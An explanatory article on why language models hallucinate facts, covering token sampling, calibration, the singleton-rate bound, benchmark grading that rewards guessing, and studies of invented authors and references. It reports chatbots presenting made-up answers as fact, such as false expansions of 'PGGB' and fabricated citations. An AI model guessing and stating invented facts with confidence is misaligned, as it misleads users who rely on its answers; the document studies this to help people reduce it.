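# Asking Language Models for Facts: How the Framing of a Prompt Changes the Risk of Hallucination

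## What a language model does when it is asked a question

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now use them to look up facts like a birthday, a dosage or the meaning of an abbreviation. The answers are often right, but some are false, even though they sound plausible and have the same tone as the right ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations.

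How often a user encounters a hallucination depends on the model, the fact requested, and the framing of the prompt. Framing here means everything in the prompt other than the fact the user wants, including any source material, the wording, what the user says about the consequences of an error, any answer options, and the requested form of answer. "When was X born?", typed into an empty chat window, has almost no framing. It is an open-ended factual question, meaning a request for a specific fact without source material or answer options. The way a model produces text mostly explains why such questions raise the risk of made-up answers and why adding to the prompt can help.

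### One token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but in other languages the pieces tend to be smaller. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a German example in which 12 words become 27 tokens.

The text in front of the model at any moment is its context: the question, any documents the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has already written in reply. From the context the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole answer is just many rounds of this, so its probability is a product:

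P(answer | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × P(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The user can change everything to the right of it, which is why framing has any effect.

Suppose the text so far is "X was born on", where X is a retired engineer whose birthday hardly anyone has written down. The example below uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, allows only five possible next tokens.

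| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| June | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| October | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| January | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The software usually samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The software divides the network's raw score for each token by the temperature, then converts the scores to probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so "March" comes up three times in ten. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the 0.30 for "March" becomes 0.09. The five squares add up to 0.225, which makes the new probability of "March"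 0.09/0.225, or 0.40. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "March" approaches 1.

(It is tempting to think that a low temperature makes a model more truthful. It makes the model more repeatable. If March had a 30% chance of being right before, it still has a 30% chance when it comes out on every run.)

Suppose the model draws "March" with probability 0.30, then "14" with probability 0.05, then "1962" with probability 0.04. The full date had a probability of 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0006. The sentence still reads well, because each token was plausible after the ones before it. Ordinary text continues "was born on" with a date, so the month names together hold 90% of the probability, and "the" probably begins a date too, as in "the 14th of March". The model therefore gives nearly all the probability to some date following, but spreads it thinly over many possible dates.

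### Where a lookup would have to come from

Jurafsky and Martin describe what happens when a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. The software puts the question after a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the user does not normally see. It splits the whole text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. The layers of the network turn those numbers into a probability distribution over the next token, in which "Charles" is likely. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. After "Charles", "Darwin" is very likely. The process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

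The answer is correct, but the model produced it without consulting a source. The network's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, link the book to Darwin, and the link is strong because it appears so often in the training text. The same steps run in the same order for X's birthday. The probabilities are spread more evenly across the possible tokens, which is useful information, but the basic loop doesn't act on it and the sampler still picks a token.

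Training does not add a check for truth. A model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. From these examples, the model learns to produce fluent language. Chen's lecture slides, *Language Models* (2026), give a clear example from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Given the opening of a sentence about students at AddisCoder, a programming course, GPT-2 continued with a fluent but almost entirely invented news story, which quoted "Dr. Nabil Al-Khalil" as the founder and gave his university post.

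Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, which helps reduce hallucination. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates much less than its predecessors, especially when it reasons, though it still hallucinates. The reasoning is also generated text, so while it can reveal a contradiction between two things the parameters encode, it cannot supply a fact they don't encode, such as a person's birthday.

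A search tool can provide information from outside the model. To use it, the model produces a command among its ordinary tokens, such as "Search[Apple Remote]". A separate program recognises the command, runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the model is asked which other device can control the program that the Apple Remote was designed for. The first search result identifies the program as Front Row. The second search, for "Front Row", fails and returns a list of similar titles. The third, for "Front Row (software)", finds the page, and the model answers "keyboard function keys".

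A search is a real lookup, and it changes the information the model uses to answer. Errors are still possible because the model may answer without issuing a search command, and when it does receive results, it turns them into an answer by the same next-token prediction as before.

### From base model to chat model

A model that has completed only this first stage of training, pretraining, is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, including a question. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early GPT model that received the request "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" and produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a sensible continuation, since requests of this sort often come in lists, but it is useless as a reply.

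Developers therefore train the base model further, in a phase called post-training, to produce a chat model. First comes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to a large collection of instructions. Next, preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better response and lowering that of the other. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the prompt is "What is malaria?", the preferred response quotes a health agency's description of the disease, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is reasonable here, but it causes trouble if the model also learns to avoid saying "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Developers then usually train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

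A conversation with a chat model is a single text that the model continues. A chat template, which is a fixed pattern of markers, shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. After the marker that begins the assistant's turn, the likely continuation is what a helpful assistant would write, which is usually an answer. The software samples one of the possible responses and shows the user only that one.

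Asking a model the same question several times can expose some of its guesses. In the paper *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer looks like a stored fact on its own, but together they look like random guesses, presumably because the model gave many dates similar probabilities.

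Whether a user can rely on the spread of probabilities depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Likewise, when a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right.

Base models do rather well by this standard. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, that share tracked their accuracy closely. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this calibration comes from pretraining. A model that put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time could improve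 its predictions by moving some of that probability elsewhere, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Chat models, which are trained further after pretraining, were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. It tested base and chat versions of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on multiple-choice exam questions and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was about 0.06 for the base versions, 0.19 for the chat versions without the template, and 0.22 for the chat versions with it. Most of the increase therefore came from post-training. Accuracy also rose, by nearly five percentage points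 in all, so post-training improved the models' exam results but made their confidence a less reliable guide to when they would be wrong.

Both studies used fairly small models, and the second used only multiple-choice questions, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for the largest commercial chatbots. But the effect was in the same direction in both. Some older evidence also suggests that post-training makes framing matter more. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the two versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and found that the chat version's answers were more sensitive to a rewording of the question.

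### A verdict or a weighting

People ask language models questions in two different ways. In ordinary chatbot question-answering, the user types a question and treats one sampled continuation as the definitive answer. In what could be called probabilistic, context-based use, the user supplies evidence and reads the output as an indication of how likely each possible answer is given that evidence. Both use the same network, distribution over tokens and sampler.

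A model with no information about X's birthday might assign each day a probability of 1/365. This distribution is perfectly calibrated, since about one in 365 of the dates given that probability is right, and it accurately represents the model's lack of information. But a single date sampled from it will be false 364 times out of 365. Sampling does not change the distribution, and the falsehood arises only when someone takes the sampled date as the answer.

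Treating a model's answer as a verdict is harmless when nearly all the probability is on one answer and that answer is true, as with Darwin and *The Origin of Species*. The probabilities also have weaknesses. A chat window does not normally display them, so the user has to get them indirectly, for instance by asking for percentages or repeating the question, and they may be too confident after post-training. Still, probabilities that heavily favor one date leave the user more room for doubt than a date given alone.

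### What does PGGB stand for?

On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots this question. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and called it "one of the most common meanings". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the letters. (The paper's note on web search seems to be missing a "not" and must mean that the chatbots either chose not to search or could not.) Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, report that an earlier Claude model gave "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist.

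Kalai and colleagues had in mind The Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership organisation for people who work in film and high-end television, which uses the initials PGGB on its website. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) presents the PanGenome Graph Builder, a piece of genetics software also called PGGB. Part of the difficulty, then, is that the question has more than one correct answer. A person who knew both meanings would ask where the questioner had seen the letters.

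Suppose the user adds, without being asked, "I saw it after a production accountant's name in the credits of a British film." The figures below are again invented. The first column of numbers gives the model's probability for each expansion when it sees only the bare question. The second gives the chance that someone asking about that expansion would have written a line like this. The last column is calculated by multiplying the two and rescaling, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

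| Expansion | Question alone | Fit with the film line | Product | With the film line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Guild of Great Britain | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.0300 | 0.78 |
| PanGenome Graph Builder | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | under 0.01 |
| All invented expansions together | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.0084 | 0.22 |

A language model does not do this calculation as a separate step, but one that predicts text well must come close to the result, because film credits and film guilds occur together in real text. One sentence raised the guild's probability from 6% to 78%. A line about DNA sequencing would have similarly raised the probability of the genetics software.

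The example also shows that a hint does little for an answer that starts with almost no probability. If training had given the guild a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.06, the same film line would raise it only to about 0.005, and nearly all the rest would go to invented answers. These would probably be more plausible, with "Production" or "Picture" in them, and so harder to spot. Pasting in a page from the guild's website works better than a hint because it puts the answer in the context, and the model only has to copy it.

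### Hallucination, abstention and a disputed word

Jurafsky and Martin define hallucination as generating factually incorrect text, especially when it involves people or facts that do not exist. OpenAI's definition adds that the statement must be plausible. From here on, hallucination means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy". This definition excludes "I'm not sure, but it might be a guild of some kind" and a false sentence in a short story that the user requested, because neither is presented as fact.

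The definition depends only on the output, not on the process that produced it. If the model happens to sample X's true birthday, the reply is not a hallucination, even though the same process produces one whenever it samples a different date. One correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of the model's reliability than it seems.

A language model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Leaving out any of these three outcomes when comparing models can be badly misleading. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older model does slightly better on the share of right answers,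 the measure developers have usually used. But the newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, so anyone who had to act on the answers would surely choose it.

Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a hallucination in people is a false perception, whereas a chatbot constructs its falsehoods. The campaigner Rose (2025) repeats this common objection in *AI's War On Truth*. Psychologists use "confabulation" to mean filling a gap in memory with invented detail and no intent to deceive, which clearly describes the PGGB answers better. Rose prefers "fakery and lying", which implies too much, since a lie requires someone who knows the truth and means to hide it. Most of the research still uses "hallucination".

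## Judging which factual questions invite a made-up answer

The risk of a made-up answer varies enormously between questions, and a user can often estimate it before asking, mainly by considering how many times the answer is likely to appear in the model's training text. The author of *The Origin of Species* is likely to be named there many thousands of times, while a retired engineer's birthday appears perhaps once or never.

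OpenAI points out that large base models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket unclosed, yet they get rare facts wrong. Spelling follows patterns that recur across millions of documents, so learning some words helps a model spell others, but learning one person's birthday doesn't help it predict another's. Kalai and colleagues formalized this difference as a mathematical bound on how often a base model must produce falsehoods.

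### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues start by replacing the hard question of how often a model produces false statements with the easier question of how well the same model could tell true statements from false ones.

We divide a finite collection of plausible statements into valid statements (V) and errors (E), and generously assume that the training text contains no errors. Half the items on a test are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. The test-taker has to label each item valid or invalid.

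Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. (A model that spread all its probability evenly over the errors would give each of them exactly 1/|E|, so the rule asks whether the model rates the statement any higher than that.) The theorem then relates the two abilities:

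error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a falsehood, and the misclassification rate is how often it mislabels an item in the test. The second term, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text.

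In a hypothetical example, a user asks a model for the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often, and the model always replies with a date. It has learned 80 of the birthdays perfectly. It has no information about the other 20, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. For each person, 364 dates are wrong, so the cut-off is 1/364.

- For the 80 people, the rule accepts the right date and rejects all the others, so there are no mistakes.
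- For the 20 people, 1/365 is just under the cut-off. The rule rejects every date, including the right one.
- Valid statements make up half the test, and a fifth of them concern the 20 people. The misclassification rate is 1/2 × 1/5, or 10%.
- Twice that is 20%. Here δ is zero and |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3%, which leaves a floor of 19.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, so in this case the bound is very nearly exact.

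The general proof splits the statements at the cut-off. Above it, the test-taker's mistakes are false statements that the model rates too highly. Each has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. Below the cut-off, the rule rejects everything, so the mistakes are valid statements, which have half the weight in the test that they have in the training text. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. Valid statements can account for only a little of that probability, since they are few and none gets more than 1/|E|, so the rest has to go to errors.

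The argument therefore depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) as one scales the probabilities above the cut-off up or down. A large δ is thus a miscalibration that is easy to correct, and pretraining tends to remove it.

The theorem rules out a model that matches the statistics of its training text and also avoids falsehoods about facts that can't be inferred from that text. It allows a model that never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in ordinary text, so δ is close to 1 and the lower bound on its hallucination rate falls below zero.

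### Facts that appear only once

In practice, nobody outside a laboratory can list which birthdays a model has learned. But a method from Alan Turing can estimate, using only the training text, what share of birthdays is missing.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday is mentioned only once. The singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, is then 20%. The Good–Turing estimate, originally Turing's, uses this rate as the probability that the next mention will concern someone new. Kalai and colleagues call that probability the missing mass. The reasoning is that each mention was equally likely to come last, and 20% of them would have been new if they had, because the person doesn't appear in the other 999.

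According to the paper, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday the model never saw. The model answers those questions with plausible dates, and nearly all of the dates are wrong.

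(It is easy to read this as a claim that models get the once-seen birthdays wrong. A model may well have memorised some of those. The singletons matter because they indicate how many other facts are missing altogether.)

The full version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts three corrections:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the 2 appears because each question has two valid replies, the true date and an abstention. With 1,000 examples, the third term is larger than 1 and the bound is useless. With 100 million, the term is about 0.015, so if the singleton rate is 20%, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method can train a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the lowest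 error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

Every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is zero and the formula's lower bound on the error rate is negative, which means it sets no minimum. This doesn't prove that models get capitals right, but it removes this reason to expect errors, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Einstein's birthday is also safe to ask about because it, too, appears many times. The risk in asking "When was X born?" therefore depends largely on who X is.

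Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They used n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of the few words before it, and small neural networks, which they trained further on generated data. They drew the training facts from distributions with a few common facts and many rare ones, and varied the shape of the distributions to change how many facts appeared only once. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once.

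They then deliberately increased miscalibration, the δ term, by repeating some training examples, which made the models overconfident about what they had seen. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. This result raises doubts about the common practice of deleting duplicates from training data. The experiments used small models and artificial facts, though, so they give little indication of how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot.

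### What the bound does not cover

The bound applies to calibrated base models, which few people use to look up facts. Post-training usually worsens calibration, which raises δ, and once δ is large the formula no longer guarantees any errors. The 20% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a chatbot gets birthdays wrong. The bound is still useful for ranking questions by risk, because post-training can teach a model to decline to answer but adds few of the thousands of obscure facts that pretraining missed.

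The mathematics also assumes that facts are random and unrelated, with one way to write each. Some real facts are easier to guess. For example, a person's nationality is partly predictable from their name and employer, so a model can do better than chance on someone who isn't in its training text. Errors in that text, however, make wrong answers more likely.

Language models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles. This is unexpected, because publications are mentioned repeatedly in reference lists, on authors' web pages and in library records, so their singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once in the training data) should be low. Kalai and colleagues think the cause may be how networks store such facts, because a network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

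"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two, to show how a model's design can cause errors. The sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" and "his mind", but the trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone in both cases. If it continues with "her" 70% of the time and "his" otherwise, it is wrong in 30% of the sentences about a woman and 70% of those about a man. When the two sentences are equally common, the average error is 50%, and changing the split does not lower it. More training text would not help either, because the model cannot represent the distinction. Modern networks can complete both sentences correctly, but they may still get a reference wrong because they have stored its title, authors, journal and year without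 firmly linking them.

### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure, but it does so only partly. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns a higher expected score than abstaining, however bad the odds are. For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 27 points on average, while one that always abstains will score none. The guessing model will also give more than 9,900 false answers, but the test doesn't penalize them.

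Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that the vast majority grade this way. Developers tend to discard data sets, network designs and training methods that lower a model's scores, so the grading affects models even if no one trains them on the benchmark itself.

To show how this could happen, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models from 2025, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table gives percentages without and then with the safeguard. The wrong and abstained shares are calculated from scores that the paper reports with and without a one-point deduction for errors.

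| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds in three of the models and by a third in the other. Accuracy fell in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard every time. With a point off for each error, the safeguard improves all four scores. (Telling the model about such a deduction in the prompt is a further step, and one that users can take too.)

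The experiment is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about what developers have done. It does not show that any developer dropped a safeguard for this reason, and it did not train the same model under two grading schemes. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini, which shows that developers can accept a small loss in accuracy. Still, chatbots have probably had more training in guessing than in declining to answer.

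### Is hallucination inherent?

Kalai and Vempala (2024) made an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a title that has encouraged the view that nothing can be done. They found an inherent statistical reason for pretrained models to hallucinate arbitrary facts, unrelated to the network's design or the quality of its data. The 2026 paper, which they co-wrote, describes hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

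The two statements are compatible because the first applies only to calibrated models. A lookup table that replies "I don't know" to anything missing from it never hallucinates, but it imitates human text so badly that the theorem does not apply to it. A chatbot can avoid hallucinating too, because it doesn't have to imitate its training text and can decline to answer.

A pessimist can reasonably reply that a model can decline at the right moments only if it can detect which of its answers are guesses, and its own signals are imperfect. In the SimpleQA experiment, the safeguard still left between 9% and 20% of questions with a wrong answer, and it also removed some right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced wrong answers by 19 percentage points and right answers by 10. A stricter safeguard would presumably remove more of both, and a chatbot that declines nearly every question isn't useful.

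That objection is about how many good answers are lost when a system abstains, which seems to be the real point of disagreement. A system that must always answer will sometimes make one up, because some answers are not available to it. Allowing it to abstain means it can avoid this, but how many good answers it withholds depends on how well it recognises its own ignorance. Researchers have measured that number in a few cases, but no theorem determines it.

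### Names that a model recognises

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes part of how this recognition works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The model declines by default because a group of internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can link to a meaning) pushes it towards "I can't answer" unless something suppresses them. When asked about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people suppress this default, and the model answers that he played basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers made up, the model declines because the default stays on. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for well-known people and asked about Batkin, the model answered, fairly consistently, that he plays chess.

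The switch responds to how familiar the name is, which the counting argument does not address. A model can recognise a name and still lack the fact the user wants. Anthropic suggests that natural hallucinations can start this way, when recognising a name turns off the default refusal even though the model knows little else about the person. If so, asking about a complete unknown may be safer than asking about somebody half-famous, such as a mid-career academic or the drummer of a band with one hit. The evidence is a case study of one small model, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation, so it gives a reason to be suspicious of half-familiar names rather than a measurement of the risk.

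### Invented authors

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) measured how the risk of hallucination changes as a fact becomes better known. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and publication years of academic papers and asked who wrote them. Nobody outside the companies can count how often a paper occurs in these models' training data, so the researchers used its citation count as a proxy. They checked this proxy against web search results and two large public collections of training text. Papers with more citations appeared more often in both, and the least-cited papers hardly appeared in the public collections at all.

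The study drew 9,108 papers from a pool of 1.92 million, spread across eight disciplines and thirteen citation levels. Its main score counts both invented and missing names as errors. If the true authors are A, B and C and the model gives A and D, then D is invented and B and C are missing, so three of the four names are errors, a rate of 75%.

For papers with 0–2 citations, the error rate was above 98% in all three models. It fell steadily as citations rose, reaching about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the most-cited papers. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%, which would lower an error rate of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to about 85% (5.9 to 1). A paper therefore has to become much better known before it is safe to ask a model who wrote it. Few papers do, since the median paper in the full collection had seven citations and 37% had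 no more than two.

Zhong and colleagues call this pattern "a fundamental property of current LLMs", which puts them nearer the side that sees hallucination as inherent. But they acknowledge that their prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to decline. The 98% therefore measures how little the models could recall, and a chatbot allowed to decline would presumably invent fewer names.

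Two further experiments suggest that a model may store facts it fails to produce. In the first, GPT-4o had to pick a paper's team of authors from four options. Even for papers with 0–2 citations, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses, though it could name almost none of those authors unaided. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model has largely stored the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. That may overstate what the model has stored, because it could also choose correctly by matching the paper's topic to the right team. The second experiment made the choice harder by replacing one true author with a real collaborator of the first author. The score dropped but stayed far above chance.

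In the second experiment, Zhong and colleagues examined the internal activity of two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, just before they began to answer. Predictions from this activity accounted for about 60% of the variation in how often papers had been cited, against 13% for predictions from the wording of the title. Suppressing the signal that predicted citations made the models invent more authors for papers that they otherwise got right. Together with Anthropic's result, this suggests that models have some internal measure of how familiar a subject is before they answer. The user doesn't see this measure, and the forced-answer prompt gave the models no chance to act on it.

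### Invented references

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models from seven developers for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The models had no web search. One prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic (the "seminal" framing), and another asked for the most significant advances of 2020–2025 (the "recent" framing). An automatic check searched for each reference in three scholarly databases and scored the match on title, authors and year.

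By this check, 74.1% of the "recent" references and 55.0% of the "seminal" ones were hallucinated. Every model hallucinated more of the recent references, by margins ranging from 12 percentage points in GPT-5-mini to 24 in Llama 4 Scout. Naser's explanation, which fits the counting argument well, is that classic papers appear in many documents, while recent ones may appear in few or may have come out after the training text was collected. The rate also differed by field. Across all the prompts, it was 27% for artificial intelligence, whose papers are mostly free to read online, and 50% for structural engineering, where many papers require a subscription.

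The hallucination rates call for more caution than the gap between them. The check classed a reference as hallucinated unless it closely matched a database record, and 58% of the references that failed were near matches to real papers. In a sample of 75 near matches, 71 were real. Counting near matches as real lowers the audit's overall rate from 42% to 17%. (The overall rate is lower than either framing's rate, probably because it includes prompts that only asked the models to choose from a list of papers.) Only 6% of the failures bore no resemblance to any published work. Most of the rest were distorted versions of real papers, as one would expect if networks store the parts of a reference without linking them firmly.

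The prompt's instructions also increased the risk of made-up citations. The models had to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also list at least eight. These requirements conflict when a model doesn't know of eight such papers, which may happen on a narrow topic.

The models Naser tested produced no invented references in 3,030 control responses, but the control prompt told them not to cite any papers. Naser concludes from these responses that invented references are "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". They show that the models followed an instruction, but not what the models would do if a user asked about a topic without mentioning references.

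### Do the newest models still invent references?

Language models make up references much less often than they used to. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One came from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the references were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a reference, though some other models still made them up. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the data as showing that the best current models fabricate references at rates at or near zero.

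This seems to conflict with the 74.1% published eight months earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from the models. Naser tested small and mid-sized ones and left out the largest, as well as those that specialise in reasoning. The strict matching rule also raised the figure, as did asking for at least eight recent papers on topics as narrow as post-tensioned timber connections. Walters and Wilder's prompts asked for short reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines. Someone asking a leading model about a broad topic is in the situation Queen and Zou tested, while someone using a free or built-in assistant that runs on a small model may be closer to Naser's.

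Newer models do not always hallucinate less. In Naser's audit, the hallucination rate fell from 45% in GPT-4o-mini to 11% in its successor, GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% in Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% in Haiku 4.5. Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, but some individual models can remain well above the trend. Monperrus, a researcher who questioned dozens of models about his own life and career, found that several made no false claims while others made several.

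Queen and Zou also separate invented references from two other problems, hallucinations in niche domains and invented names of software packages, which have lessened but not disappeared. Models seem to have improved first on well-documented facts, as the counting argument would predict, and obscure facts still call for care.

### Warning signs

A question deserves suspicion, whichever model receives it, when one or more of these apply:

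- The answer probably exists in only one or two places, such as an obituary or the minutes of a town meeting.
- It is an arbitrary detail, like a date or a page number, that nobody could work out from other facts.
- The name is familiar but the particular fact about it is obscure.
- The question concerns the last year or two, or a field whose literature is mostly behind paywalls.
- Several details have to belong together, as the title, authors and year of a reference do.
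- The prompt demands a set number of items. In Zhong and colleagues' study, even when GPT-4o had at least one author right, 34% of the names it put first were wrong, and 76% of those it put tenth.

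## Giving the model the material to answer from

A user can add information to the context, even though they can't change how often a fact appeared in the training text. If the prompt includes a page that gives X's birthday, the model doesn't need to have learned the date in training.

Putting the page in the prompt turns a recall task into a reading task. Instead of producing the answer from its parameters, as it does with Darwin and *The Origin of Species*, the model has to find the answer in the prompt and repeat it. Models are much better at this because ordinary text often repeats itself. An article that mentions a Dr Okafor in its first paragraph will probably mention "Okafor" again in its fourth, so a model trained to predict articles learns to copy from earlier in the text. It does this through a mechanism called attention, which weighs the earlier tokens each time the model computes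 the next one and draws most heavily on the relevant ones.

The training text also contains many passages followed by questions and answers, as in textbooks and exam papers, and the answers nearly always agree with the passage. So when a prompt includes a passage that gives a date, the model puts most of its probability on that date instead of spreading it over thousands.

### One question with three prompts

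Suppose a user wants to know X's date of birth, which is 9 October 1950, and has two documents. A club newsletter reads "X turned 70 on 9 October 2020". A company notice reads "X retired on 30 June 2016, aged 65". The table gives invented probabilities for the model's reply when the prompt contains only the question, the question and the newsletter, or the question and the notice.

| Reply | No passage | Newsletter | Retirement notice |
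|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 1950 | under 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.002 |
| Any other date | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.698 |
| Abstention | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Subtracting 70 years gives the date of birth, which the newsletter doesn't state. The 2% for other dates covers mistakes such as copying 2020 as the birth year.

The notice concerns the right person and includes a date and an age, but it doesn't contain the answer. Someone who was 65 on 30 June 2016 was born between 1 July 1950 and 30 June 1951, which leaves 365 possible days. The best reply would give that range. In the example, the model names a single day 70% of the time, and about one in 365 of those guesses is right.

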